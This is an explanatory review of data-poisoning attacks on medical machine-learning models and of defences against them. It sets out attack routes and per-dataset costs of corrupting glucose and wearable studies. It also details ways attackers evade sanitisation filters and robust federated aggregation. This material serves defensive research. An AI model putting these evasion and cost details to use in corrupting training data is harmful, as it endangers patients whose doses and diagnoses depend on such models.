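Whether an attack takes 12 false contributors or 1,000, someone has to get their data into the training set. An attacker could break into a device, an app or a company's servers, or feed false signals to a genuine sensor. They could also open fake accounts, or enter false records as an employee or a paid patient. Breaking into a company's servers could reach the most records, but joining a small study is probably the cheapest way to corrupt it.

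| Route | What the attacker needs | Main cost | Records gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into a device or app | A security flaw, and often physical closeness | Time spent on each patient | Usually one patient's |
| Break into a company's servers | A way in, and the ability to change stored data | Getting in and staying hidden | Up to the whole archive |
| Give a sensor false signals | Someone next to the sensor | Time spent at each sensor | One patient's, or everyone's on a shared device |
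| Enter data as an employee | A job that includes recording data | Risk of dismissal or prosecution | Possibly hundreds of patients' |
| Pay patients | People willing to lie | Payments and secrecy | One person's per recruit |
| Open fake accounts | A programme that doesn't check who signs up | Plausible data for each account | One invented person's per account |

### Devices and apps

Elnawawy and colleagues simulated an attack on a glucose-prediction system in which the attacker uses a known Bluetooth flaw to replace glucose readings on their way to the phone. To keep the false readings believable, the attacker also reads the patient's meals and insulin doses from the phone. The goal is for the model to predict high glucose when the patient's glucose is normal or low, so that the system recommends insulin the patient does not need.

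The team used stored data from six people with type 1 diabetes and a public forecasting model, because the manufacturer of the app they had in mind keeps its algorithm secret. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the patients.

| Attack | Fasting | After a meal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal glucose predicted as high | 67.4% to 100% | 44.2% to 97.9% |
| Low glucose predicted as high | 72.4% to 100% | 28.0% to 100% |

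This was an evasion attack on a trained model, but training data travel the same path. Elnawawy and colleagues did not test whether the altered readings could poison a later model, and they relied on published Bluetooth flaws instead of breaking into a sensor.

Their later papers, which also deal with evasion, describe the path in more detail. *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) notes that many glucose monitors send readings over Bluetooth without encryption. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) adds malware and insecure software between the sensor and the app as possible entry points.

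Bluetooth attacks are a slow way to poison a model, because the attacker has to be near each patient. The patients in the Johns Hopkins glucose model's dataset each supplied about 94 days of readings, one every five minutes. To alter 2% of that data, an attacker would have to keep equipment within range of each of 12 patients for three months and intercept their readings. Malware on phones would avoid this problem, and a flaw in the app might let one attack work on all its users.

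Official warnings describe security flaws in home medical devices, but few of these flaws clearly allow someone to send false readings. For example, *Apollo Pharmacy Blood Glucose Monitoring System APG-01 BT* (2026), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers a Bluetooth glucose meter used in India. An attacker could obtain health information from the meter and stop the owner from connecting to it, but the advisory's summary does not mention altered readings.

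Flaws in a home heart monitor come closer to giving an attacker a way to supply false data. Medtronic (2025) published a bulletin on the MyCareLink monitor, which sends data from implanted heart devices to the company's network. CISA warns that the monitor's storage is unencrypted, so anyone with physical access can read and modify its files. CISA also says an attacker could manipulate how the monitor functions. This doesn't show that someone could upload false heart data, and an attacker would need physical access to each monitor.

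### Company servers

An intruder in a company's servers could in principle alter thousands of patients' records. Criminals already buy and sell this kind of access. In August 2026, CISA, the FBI and the US health department updated a warning about Medusa, a ransomware group that locks victims' data and threatens to publish it. According to National Law Review's *Medusa Ransomware Hitting Healthcare Industry's Unpatched Software Vulnerabilities*, the group and its affiliates have hit more than 500 victims, including some medical organisations. They pay brokers between US$100 and US$1 million to break into a company and give them access.

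Those prices are for companies in general, and they cover only the initial access. A poisoner would then have to find the archive used for training, gain permission to change it, and alter it without breaking anything that staff would notice. Medical device makers have suffered intrusions. Medtronic's bulletin, updated in May 2026, mentions a separate event in which someone gained unauthorised access to its systems. But an intruder who can copy data may not be able to change them.

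Breaking into computer systems became cheaper during 2026. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a marked rise since September in attacks by AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) calls these attacks fast and low-cost. The attackers combine cheap open models with software built to test a company's defences, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The agents search more thoroughly than people, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run on many targets.

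They also reduce the skill an attacker needs. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes a ransomware attack in which an AI agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds. A researcher at Sysdig, the security company that uncovered the case, thought someone with no ransomware skills could do much the same. The agent seems to have made basic mistakes, though. It may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and it did not encrypt the data in a way that would have let the victim recover them.

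Mistakes like these matter even more for poisoning. A ransomware gang only has to stay hidden until it has locked the data, but a poisoner has to stay hidden until a developer has trained on the altered records, which may take months. If the company discovers the intrusion first, it can restore a backup or discard the records from that period. The NCSC considers the current tools noisy and easy to detect, but Martin reports that it warned future ones may be stealthier. The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

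A quieter method is to log in as someone with permission to change records. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* cites the NCSC's annual report, which found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through one of four routes, including misuse of valid accounts. An intruder with a data manager's password could edit records much as the manager would. The NCSC's figures cover all kinds of break-ins and do not show how often intruders have altered patient data.

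### False signals at the sensor

The easiest way to supply false data through a working sensor requires no technical skill. A participant lends their watch to a healthier friend, and the watch records the friend's pulse as the participant's. A cryptographic signature on the readings would not reveal the swap, because the genuine device would sign them.

Outsiders would find it harder to control what a sensor records. Elnawawy and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which radiation from mobile phones made home glucose meters less accurate. Such interference adds errors, but an attacker who wants to bias a model in a particular direction has to control the readings.

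They also list an infrared-light attack on the type of camera used by Oxehealth Vital Signs, a monitor that measures pulse and breathing by video. Research on self-driving cars, where the attack comes from, suggests that light invisible to people can mislead such a camera. It does not suggest that anyone can use the attack to make a patient's pulse look 20 beats per minute faster.

Elnawawy and colleagues name the Oxehealth monitor and software that reconstructs X-ray images as two examples of systems open to training-time attacks through shared equipment. If two new patients used a shared monitor each day, compromising it would corrupt 730 patients' records in a year. A compromised personal glucose sensor would corrupt only one patient's records, however many readings it took.

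### Employees

Abtahi considers insiders with routine access the most feasible threat. These include radiology technicians, pathology staff, people who document patient visits, data analysts and research coordinators. They could alter the records they normally handle, but Abtahi assumes they have no access to the model's code or the training system.

Supplying false patient data takes very little money or effort. A research coordinator who wanted to add 250 false records over six months would need about ten a week. The obstacle is the risk of being caught, which depends on which records someone checks. In one of Abtahi's examples, 50 hospitals train a model together and one of them includes 250 false records among its 20,000. Those are 1.25% of that hospital's records, but only 0.025% of the total if every hospital contributes equally. The hospital therefore has a better chance of noticing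 them than the consortium does.

In a study that uses wearables, staff may be unable to change readings that go straight from the sensor to a server, but they might still control who enrols and which diagnosis goes with each person's readings. As the heart-rhythm experiment showed, to plant a backdoor an attacker needs to control both the diagnosis and the signal.

### Paid patients

In the most elaborate of Abtahi's scenarios, someone recruits 200 to 500 people to visit a health system's clinics over 12 to 18 months, or between 11 and 42 fake patients a month. This requires no break-in or insider. Each recruit describes invented symptoms from a script. They might report unusual heart symptoms, play them down as probably just stress, and say that the trouble began after a change of diet. An AI scribe, software that turns consultations into written notes, accurately records what they say.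 The health system later trains its models on its notes, and the false ones make up less than 0.1% of them.

Healthy recruits could report false symptoms without anyone having to falsify their diagnoses. Tests would correctly find no heart disease, and a model could learn that people who describe their symptoms this way are well. It would then be more likely to miss heart disease in a real patient who used the same words. Teaching the model to diagnose heart disease in healthy people would be harder, because tests would show that an invented heart attack hadn't happened.

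The attacker would face the same problem as with other natural triggers. Genuine heart patients also blame stress, so a common phrase would be a weaker trigger, and a rare one would seldom affect anyone. Abtahi does not test this trade-off.

The paper puts the payments at 100 to 400 US dollars per recruit, or 20,000 dollars in total for 200 people at the lower rate and 200,000 dollars for 500 at the higher one. A summary table in the paper has "US $50-200,000" instead, so the lower limit is uncertain. Neither figure includes the cost of the consultations, or of writing the scripts and organising hundreds of people. Abtahi argues that fraud checks might miss the scheme because the visits really take place and the billing is accurate, though an insurer might dispute that billing for invented illnesses is accurate.

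Keeping the plan secret may be harder than paying for it. Suppose each recruit independently has a 1% chance of giving it away. The chance that nobody does is

$$0.99^{200}\approx 13\%$$

with 200 recruits and about 0.7% with 500. An organiser could hide the purpose from the recruits, but they would still know that someone had paid them to lie to a doctor.

Abtahi rates confidence in this scenario as low and says it has no precedent. Abtahi suggests several possible culprits, but gives no case in which any of them did this: insurers that want to pay out less, drug companies that want doctors to prescribe their products, competing health systems, and groups hostile to a particular population. Abtahi also argues that privacy law discourages hospitals from comparing patients' visits to find coordinated ones, but concedes that the law allows this and that the obstacles are mainly practical.

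### What it would cost to join a device study

The same payments would buy a much larger share of the data in a sensor study, because those studies have so few participants. The table shows how many fake participants would make up 2% of several datasets if everyone contributed the same amount of data, and what they would cost at Abtahi's rates. In the warfarin experiments, 2% false records raised the median error by about 30%.

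| Dataset | Genuine participants | Fake participants for 2% | Payments in US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins glucose model | 592 | 12 | 1,200 to 4,800 |
| MetaboNet | 3,135 | 64 | 6,400 to 25,600 |
| Apple's labelled blood-pressure set | 3,216 | 66 | 6,600 to 26,400 |
| SensorFM, second stage | 13,985 | 285 | 28,500 to 114,000 |
| Tidepool donors | 50,000 | 1,020 | 102,000 to 408,000 |
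| SensorFM, first stage | 5 million | 102,041 | 10.2 million to 40.8 million |

These figures indicate the scale of the cost, not the actual price of an attack. An attacker cannot join a study that has finished recruiting. Wearing a sensor for three months is more work than visiting a clinic, and someone without diabetes would struggle to enter a study that checks medical records. Still, payments of a few thousand dollars would deter few attackers, so a small study has to rely on checking its participants.

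Fake accounts could replace paid people wherever a programme doesn't check who signs up. An account costs almost nothing to open, but it has to contain data that look real. Realistic data are easiest to produce in a symptom app, where users type every answer and a language model could cheaply write thousands of different ones. They are harder to produce where each account needs a physical device.

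Limits on sign-ups would make such an attack slower and more expensive. The NCSC's November advice, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, includes restricting how fast new accounts can be created, especially with disposable email addresses, and using challenges that are hard for automated tools to pass. The advice is for online services in general. A health study can also require proof of identity or a clinic visit, but each extra requirement will put off some genuine volunteers, and busy people and those with poor access to clinics are likely to be among the first to drop out.

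### Fraud for money

People who falsify health data to get paid can corrupt a model's training data without knowing that the data will be used that way. If an insurer rewards customers for walking, they have a reason to make their trackers count steps that nobody took. If a study pays its volunteers, some may join twice or claim an illness they don't have. A clinic that earns a fee for every patient it monitors at home has a reason to report monitoring that never happened.

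Suppose a walk lowers a patient's glucose by 30 mg/dL on average, but 10% of the walks in the training data never took place and glucose did not change during them. A model that learns the average effect will find

$$0.9\times 30+0.1\times 0=27\text{ mg/dL}.$$

The model will therefore predict glucose 3 mg/dL too high after a real walk, and an insulin system that relies on it might deliver slightly too much insulin. If 40% of the walks were invented, the model would learn that a walk lowers glucose by 18 mg/dL, and the error would grow to 12 mg/dL.

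Fraud for money causes only a small error unless it is common, because nobody has chosen the false records to do the most damage. But it could reach a scale that a deliberate attacker could not afford, because the reward scheme pays the fraudsters, while an attacker has to pay every recruit. The fraudsters also don't need to coordinate, so none of them can expose the others. Everyone in a step-counting scheme has a reason to overstate their steps, so collecting more data from the same scheme will not make the errors cancel out.

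A developer could reduce the problem by finding out why people supplied the data. Step counts are probably more trustworthy from customers who lose nothing by reporting an inactive day than from customers who earn a discount for walking more. Glucose readings from a patient who uses them to set insulin doses should be more trustworthy still, since a false reading would harm that patient first.

### The incident record

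In 2024, Elnawawy and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a real attack on a blood glucose management system. They pointed to pacemakers as a warning, but the news article they cite is about a recall of 500,000 devices over the risk of hacking. Abtahi's 2026 scenarios are hypothetical, and neither paper describes a confirmed poisoning of a medical model that doctors or patients were using.

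How much this silence proves depends on how likely a poisoning would be to come to light. If $k$ attacks had happened and each had an independent chance $d$ of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be

$$(1-d)^k.$$

If $d$ is 10%, there is a 59% chance that none of five attacks would be reported, but only a 0.5% chance that none of 50 would be. The lack of reports would then be good evidence against dozens of attacks, but not against a handful.

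Nobody knows the real value of $d$, but there are reasons to think it is low. A company that finds a poisoned model's errors may take them for ordinary inaccuracy and retrain the model without investigating the cause. Many manufacturers may not be looking for attacks. Elnawawy and colleagues examined 20 AI medical devices and found that more than 80% of their makers either published nothing about how they had assessed security risks or used inadequate methods.

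Ransomware is different because the criminals have to contact the victim to get paid. Medusa's 500 victims show that attackers often get into organisations that hold valuable data, including medical ones. Those attackers chose to lock and steal the data, which brings in money quickly. This is some evidence that criminals who want money have had little use for poisoning so far, but it is weaker evidence about an insider with a grudge or a company that would profit from a biased model.

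## Whether checks on data and model updates catch false contributions

Developers can remove an attacker's records from a dataset before training. Published checks work very well against crude false records, and one almost completely undid an attack on warfarin doses. They work much less well when the attacker knows how the check operates. Most also discard some genuine patients' records, often those of the patients least like everyone else.

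### Checks designed to find errors

Range checks miss plausible false readings, such as a glucose value of 142 mg/dL that should have been 70. A rate check, which compares each reading with the one before it, can flag a false record that drops from 142 to 70 mg/dL in five minutes, because glucose normally changes far more slowly than 14 mg/dL a minute. But an attacker can spread the same drop over an hour, and the resulting fall of 1.2 mg/dL a minute looks like an ordinary response to insulin.

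Cross-sensor checks are harder to beat than checks on a single signal. If a watch counts 6,000 steps while the wearer's heart rate stays at its resting level, at least one of the two signals is probably wrong. An attacker has to falsify all the signals consistently to pass. Someone who intercepts the Bluetooth link from one glucose sensor can't do that, but malware on the phone that collects every signal could. These checks also miss a participant who lends a watch to a healthier friend, because the friend's pulse, steps and sleep are consistent.

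Companies also validate digital measures before relying on them. They test whether the sensor measures correctly (verification), whether the algorithm turns its signal into the right number of steps or hours of sleep (analytical validation), and whether that number is meaningful for patients' health (clinical validation). These tests show that a type of device works, but they provide little evidence about whether a particular contributor is honest. A watch that passes all of them can still record a friend's pulse as the contributor's if the friend wears it.

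### Trimming the records that fit worst

Along with their warfarin attack, Jagielski and colleagues proposed a defence called TRIM. It doesn't test whether a record is plausible in itself, only whether it fits the pattern in the rest of the data. Suppose a dataset has $n$ genuine records and $p$ false ones. TRIM then works as follows:

1. Pick $n$ records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Calculate the model's error on every record, including those left out, and keep the $n$ records with the smallest errors.
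3. Refit the model to the records it kept.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error on the kept records stops changing.

The simplest model predicts the average dose for everyone. Five genuine patients need 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32 mg of warfarin a week, and an attacker adds a false record of 90 mg. If TRIM starts with a random five of the six records and leaves out the 32 mg one, the first average is 41.6 mg. The false record is 48.4 mg from that average, and no genuine record is more than 13.6 mg from it, so TRIM drops the false record. The next average is 30 mg, the correct average for the genuine patients.

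Jagielski and colleagues compared TRIM with three older methods: Huber regression, RANSAC and rejection on negative impact (RONI). RANSAC fits models to random samples of the data and discards records that lie too far from them. RONI trains the model with and without each record, and discards the record if including it makes predictions much worse. The table shows the mean squared error for ridge regression on house prices after the optimised attack.

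| Defence | Error compared with the clean model |
|---|---|
| None | 60 times as large |
| Huber regression | 198 times |
| RONI | 71 times |
| RANSAC | 4.7 times |
| TRIM | Within 1% |

Huber regression and RANSAC failed because they were designed for random errors, which scatter in all directions and are mostly easy to see. The attack's false records were inliers, similar enough to genuine records to pass as normal, but they all pulled the model the same way. RONI was designed to stop attackers, but in spam filters, where a single malicious email can do a lot of damage. One false record among hundreds does hardly any harm by itself. TRIM stayed within 1% of the clean model on the warfarin data too, and took 0.02 seconds, compared with 14.8 for RONI.

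### What TRIM guarantees

TRIM also comes with a mathematical bound. Let $\alpha=p/n$ be the number of false records per genuine one, $\theta^\ast$ the model trained on clean data, and $\hat\theta$ the best possible solution to TRIM's problem, meaning the model and the set of $n$ records that give the lowest loss of all. Then some set $D'$ of at least $(1-\alpha)n$ genuine records satisfies

$$\text{MSE}(D',\hat\theta)\;\le\;\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)L(D_{tr},\theta^\ast).$$

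The formula holds because the $n$ genuine records are one of the sets TRIM could choose, so the set with the lowest loss has a loss no higher than theirs. At most $\alpha n$ of the chosen records are false, which leaves at least $(1-\alpha)n$ genuine ones. Even if these genuine records account for all of the squared error, dividing it among $(1-\alpha)n$ records instead of $n$ multiplies the average by only $1/(1-\alpha)$, the bracketed factor in the formula.

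With $\alpha=20\%$, or 20 false records for every 100 genuine ones (a poisoning rate of 16.7%), the factor is 1.25. At a poisoning rate of 20%, $\alpha$ is 25% and the factor is 1.33. Either factor would be excellent for a dosing model, but the bound has some large gaps.

TRIM's guarantee applies to the best possible solution, which no efficient method is certain to find, so TRIM may stop at a worse one. TRIM still did well in the experiments, so this gap matters mostly to someone who wants a guarantee. A more practical difficulty is that TRIM requires $p$, the number of false records, as an input, and a developer who knew that number would probably already know a good deal about the attack.

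The most serious gap for medicine is that the bound does not limit the error for up to $\alpha n$ genuine patients. In the warfarin experiment, which had about 467 genuine training records, that would be as many as 93 people at $\alpha=20\%$.

### How trimming can remove rare patients

Suppose the earlier example had a sixth genuine patient, who needs only 5 mg a week, and the attacker submitted a less extreme record of 45 mg. The correct average would be 25.8 mg. TRIM is told that one of the seven records is false, so it drops the one that fits worst, which is the genuine 5 mg record. It keeps the false 45 mg record, and the average becomes 32.5 mg. Without a defence, the average would have been 28.6 mg, so trimming made the error larger.

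A real dosing equation includes gene variants and predicts very low warfarin doses for some patients. But dosing models are inaccurate for low-dose patients, and TRIM is most likely to remove records that the model fits badly. In Liu and colleagues' warfarin data, only 12 of 4,798 patients had two copies of the gene variant CYP2C9\*3. A developer who assumed that 2% of the records were false would discard 96 records, which could include those of all 12 patients.

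The model would then have no data showing that these patients need a low dose, and it might recommend an ordinary one. This could happen without an attacker. The wrong doses would barely change the average error, since 12 patients are 0.25% of the dataset. A developer could easily count how many patients of each genotype TRIM had removed, but this check covers only groups someone has thought to list.

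### Guessing how many records are false

Müller and colleagues tested how TRIM performs when the developer misjudges the share of false records. They made 4% of the records false in three datasets, including the warfarin data, and ran TRIM with assumed rates from 0% to 10%. When the assumed rate was too low, false records stayed in, and when it was too high, TRIM deleted genuine records and predictions for new cases got worse.

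Their improved version, iTrim, tries a series of rates and measures the model's error on the records it keeps. Removing false records makes this error fall steeply, but once they are gone, removing more records lowers it only slightly. iTrim chooses the first rate that brings almost no improvement over the one before it.

With 2% false records in the warfarin data, iTrim reduced the median error from 11.07 to 8.51 mg a week, almost exactly its level without an attack. The number of acceptable doses also returned to normal. A run took about 1.6 minutes on average, which is very little time compared with the years a developer may spend collecting the data.

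This test used only the Flip attack, whose false doses are so extreme that each has a very large error once the model fits the genuine patients. These large errors let iTrim detect where to stop trimming. Less extreme false records would probably make the change in slope harder to find. Huber regression also did well against Flip but failed against optimised records.

Wen and colleagues criticised TRIM for a different reason. In the worst case, its running time could grow exponentially with the size of the dataset, although Jagielski and colleagues never saw it need more than a few dozen rounds. Wen and colleagues' alternative, Proda, draws many small groups of records at random, fits a line to each group, and keeps the records closest to the best line. If 20% of the records are false, the chance that a group of $\gamma$ records is entirely genuine is $0.8^\gamma$. To be 99.999% sure of at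 least one clean group, Proda needs about

$$\beta=\frac{\ln(0.00001)}{\ln(1-0.8^{\gamma})}$$

groups. Each group must contain more records than the model has features. With three features, $\gamma$ is at least 4 and 22 groups are enough. The team's version of the warfarin data has 204 features, which would require about $8\times10^{20}$ groups. They used only the first three when testing defences, because of the computing cost.

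They also compared the defences by how well a line fitted the records each one kept. Both TRIM and Proda did better than clean data on this measure, as expected of methods that keep the records that fit best. The measure doesn't show whether new patients would get the right dose.

### Attackers who plan around the filter

A filter should be judged by how well it works against someone trying to get past it. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to evade filters and tested them against five kinds of sanitisation, using models that sort text into two classes. Two of the filters removed records far from the average for their class. The other three, respectively, removed records that a model fitted badly, records that departed from the main patterns of variation in the data, and records far from their five nearest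 neighbours.

The attackers added three false records for every 100 genuine ones, which raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%.

One trick was to put the false records close together, so that each had near neighbours even if the whole group was far from everyone else. In a glucose study, six fake patients with similar readings could pass a check that flags records far from their nearest neighbours. The people who assembled MetaboNet removed duplicates, but small random changes to each fake record would get round a search for exact copies.

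Another attack works against filters that remove badly fitting records. The attacker looks for a decoy, a set of model parameters that makes many mistakes on new cases but still fits the training data fairly well. The attacker then searches for false records that will lead training to the decoy and that the decoy fits closely. By the time the developer checks which records fit badly, the model has already shifted to fit the false ones. This filter resembles a single round of TRIM, so TRIM may be vulnerable too, although its repeated refitting may make it harder to evade.

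Koh and colleagues also found that a stronger penalty on large weights can make a model easier to poison. Although the penalty limits the influence of any single record, it also makes the model less able to fit a few false records separately, so they distort its other predictions.

These attackers had a big advantage because they knew the genuine training data, the filter and the test set. Every older attack that Koh and colleagues tried failed against the filters, which supports the sceptics' view that an ordinary attacker would struggle. Sanitisation therefore seems to stop people who haven't prepared for it. For the Johns Hopkins glucose model, three false records per 100 genuine ones would mean about 18 fake patients, but designing effective data for them would take far more knowledge than recruiting them.

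### Screening wearable data with language models

Shahid and Imteaj, who designed the label-flipping attack on activity data, later worked on a defence with Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025). In *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*, they give a language model a stretch of motion-sensor readings and the activity label that came with them. They prompt the model to act as an expert and reason step by step about whether the label fits. If it doesn't, the model suggests a corrected label.

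The team prompted GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini with no worked examples, one example, or several. This approach avoids the need to train a detector on a large labelled dataset and retrain it whenever devices change. An earlier version that used no examples was better at spotting wrong labels than at correcting them.

The language model has to recognise an activity to spot a wrong label for it. Mithsara and colleagues cite another system that identified daily activities from home sensors without being given examples. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and mistaken identifications, was 0.94 on one dataset and 0.80 on another. Adding examples raised the first score to 0.96 and left the second at 0.80. These models are older, and current ones would probably do better.

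Even a good screener would raise many false alarms, because most data are genuine. Suppose it catches 90% of false labels and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. Among 10,000 readings with 100 false labels, it would flag 90 false labels and 990 correct ones, so one in 12 flagged readings would have a false label. If the developer deleted every flagged reading, the dataset would lose a tenth of its correctly labelled readings, and most of those would probably come from people who move unusually, such as patients with a limp or a tremor.

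The method also depends on a contradiction between the signal and its label. Glucose forecasting has no separate label, because the forecasting model learns to predict the later readings. If an attacker invents a smooth and consistent glucose record, the language model has nothing to check it against, except perhaps the meals and insulin doses. If the language model runs on another company's servers, the developer also has to send patients' readings there.

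### Comparing contributors' updates

In federated learning the server has no records to inspect, so it compares updates. Suppose five contributors send changes for one parameter. Four are honest and send 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 3.0, the last from a patient whose glucose behaves unusually. The fifth is an attacker and sends −19. The average of the honest updates is 1.5. The table shows what different aggregation rules would produce.

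| Rule | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Average all updates | −2.6 |
| Median | Take the middle value for each parameter | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the largest and smallest values, then average the rest | 1.0 |
| Krum | Use the one update closest to its nearest neighbours | 1.0 |
| FLTrust | Weight each update by its agreement with a trusted one | 1.0 |

Krum scores each update by adding up its squared distances to its nearest neighbours, in this case the nearest two. The update 1.0 has the lowest score of the five, $0.2^2+0.2^2=0.08$, so Krum keeps it and discards the other four.

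FLTrust requires the server to hold a small clean dataset, from which it computes its own update $\Delta_0$. It gives contributor $k$ a trust score $s_k$, the cosine of the angle between the two updates, or zero if they point in opposite directions. It also shrinks or stretches every update to the size of the server's own:

$$\frac{\sum_k s_k\,\dfrac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\,\Delta_k}{\sum_k s_k},\qquad s_k=\max\bigl(0,\cos(\Delta_k,\Delta_0)\bigr).$$

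If the server's update is +1, the attacker's score is zero and each honest update becomes 1.

All four robust rules stop the attacker, but they also produce 1.0 instead of 1.5 because they ignore the unusual patient's update or cut it to the standard size. This loss is small with one parameter and five people, but if it happens in every round, the model may never learn from the unusual patients' data.

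In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that such rules do much worse when contributors' data differ. Each test had two versions, one in which every contributor held a similar mixture of images and one in which the mixtures were uneven. The table shows some of the results for images of digits. Accuracy is averaged over several untargeted attacks, with contributors sending an update after every training step. The last column is averaged over several targeted attacks, most of them backdoors, and over both kinds of mixture.

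| Rule | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, uneven data | Targeted attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 42.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% | 69.2% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% | 29.1% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 18.8% |

Without an attack, uneven data reduced accuracy only slightly, from an average of 96.9% with similar data to 93.7%. The attacks caused most of the harm, because false updates are harder to detect when honest ones vary widely. The trimmed mean performed worse than no defence.

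FLTrust was the clear exception, because it compares contributors' updates with one the server computes from trusted reference data. *XFED* (2026), which describes an attack that got past eight defences, accepts that such data help but argues that using them conflicts with the federated principle of keeping contributors' data off the server. That objection is weaker in medicine, where a manufacturer may already hold clinical study data from participants it has checked and who agreed to this use. But the reference group has to include unusual patients, or their honest updates may point away from the server's and get a trust score of zero.

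### Honest contributors who look suspicious

Other recent defences try to sort honest contributors from dishonest ones. *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) converts each update into a string of symbols, which makes small differences stand out, and groups similar strings. If more than one group appears, the server divides the contributors in two and excludes the smaller group. A second step reduces the effect of any attackers who remain.

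The team tested this check on handwriting from 50 people. It caught every attacker in several kinds of attack. With no attackers present, it classified only about 80% of contributors correctly, wrongly flagging about ten of the 50 as attackers. When 10% of contributors used one of the subtler attacks, it classified 79% of contributors correctly, which is worse than the 90% it would have achieved by labeling everyone honest.

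The final model's accuracy was around 83%, compared with 84.5% for plain averaging without an attack, so losing a fifth of the writers lowered average accuracy only slightly. A writer with odd handwriting loses nothing important when the server ignores them. But in a network of hospitals, the server might ignore the two that treat children, and the model could then be less accurate for those patients.

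Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, try to avoid such mistakes by starting from a few contributors (at least two) known to be honest. The server uses them to identify the honest group, then generates artificial updates around the group's edge, which can connect scattered honest updates to it. The method relies on the assumption that attackers' updates resemble one another more than honest updates do. That assumption fits an attacker who sends the same update from many devices, but not necessarily one who varies it.

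*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns what honest updates look like during early training rounds and excludes later ones that differ too much. The paper reports that this raised accuracy for the type of case under attack by 43% to 65%. The method assumes that no attacker takes part in the early rounds, which a hospital could arrange by starting with a few trusted departments. But patients' data also changes over time, so the method could mistake everyone who uses a new kind of insulin or a new generation of sensors for an attacker.

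### Privacy against inspection

All of these rules require the server to have access to each update separately. With secure aggregation, the server in the five-person example could compute only the sum, −13. That sum would show that something was wrong but not who had sent the −19, and a more careful attacker would keep the sum looking normal.

Range proofs solve part of this problem by limiting the size of each update, but an update within the limits can still be false. Each contributor encrypts its update and attaches a cryptographic proof that the numbers inside lie within agreed limits. The server can check the proof without learning the numbers. If the limits are −2 and 2, the attacker can send nothing lower than −2, instead of −19. The honest value of 3.0 must also be reduced to 2, and the average becomes 0.6. That is much better than −2.6, but it is less than half of the honest average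 of 1.5.

The server could also add up the updates in small groups and compare the groups. With 100 contributors in groups of ten, it would see ten sums and could take their median. Each person's update would stay hidden in a sum of ten, but six attackers in six different groups could corrupt most of the sums. Zhang, Liu and colleagues' benchmark included a rule called bucketing, which also combines updates in groups, but to cope with uneven data rather than to protect privacy. Under untargeted attacks, the digits model averaged 38.5% accuracy with bucketing and 62.4% with plain averaging.

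Finding a coordinated attack on a pooled dataset requires comparing many patients' records to see whether they are suspiciously alike. Privacy law may discourage this, but Abtahi concedes that it doesn't forbid it. The EU's data protection regulation recognises network and information security as a legitimate reason for processing personal data, as long as the processing is necessary and proportionate. In the United States, the HIPAA security rules require hospitals to review records of activity in their systems. Neither was written with poisoned training data in mind, and the EU requires an additional legal basis for processing health data, so a cautious hospital may still hesitate to compare records.

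The order in which data is checked and anonymized matters more than the law. A company that knows which account and device each reading came from can run its checks before removing those identifiers. Researchers who receive only the anonymized data can still compare the contents of records, but they can't tell whether 12 donors share an address.

### Limiting influence without finding the attacker

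If false records can look genuine, a developer may do better to limit every contributor's influence. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) lists ways to do this, including adding random noise, combining the predictions of many models and limiting the size of each training step.

Differential privacy is the best-known form of this idea. A training method is differentially private if changing one contributor's data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\eta}$, where a smaller $\eta$ means stronger privacy. If $k$ contributors' data are false, the probability is multiplied by at most $e^{k\eta}$.

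Suppose training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a model that recommends a dangerous dose for a certain patient. With $\eta=0.1$ and 12 false contributors, this chance can rise to at most $e^{1.2}\times1\%$, or about 3.3%, whatever strategy the attacker uses. But with $\eta=1$, the multiplier is $e^{12}$, or about 163,000, so the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The guarantee also has to cover all of a person's readings together, not just each reading separately, since one person can supply tens of thousands of them.

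The protection comes from noise, which small studies can't easily afford. To publish one average of values between 0 and 400 mg/dL with $\eta=0.1$, a standard method adds random noise with a typical size of

$$\frac{400}{0.1\times n}.$$

That noise is about 7 mg/dL for the 592 people behind the Johns Hopkins glucose model, compared with 0.0008 mg/dL for five million people. These amounts are for a single number, and a model with thousands of parameters needs far more noise. This defence therefore reduces accuracy most on small datasets, which are also the easiest to poison.

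Certified defences give a guarantee for each prediction. CRFL, the certified defence in Zhang, Liu and colleagues' benchmark, limits the size of the shared model's parameters, adds noise to them, and then combines the predictions of many noisy copies. On digits, targeted attacks still succeeded 76.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% under plain averaging. On photographs, its average accuracy under untargeted attacks was 51.4%, below the 57.2% of plain averaging. The certificate covers only attacks up to a certain strength, and these were evidently stronger, so the results don't disprove it.

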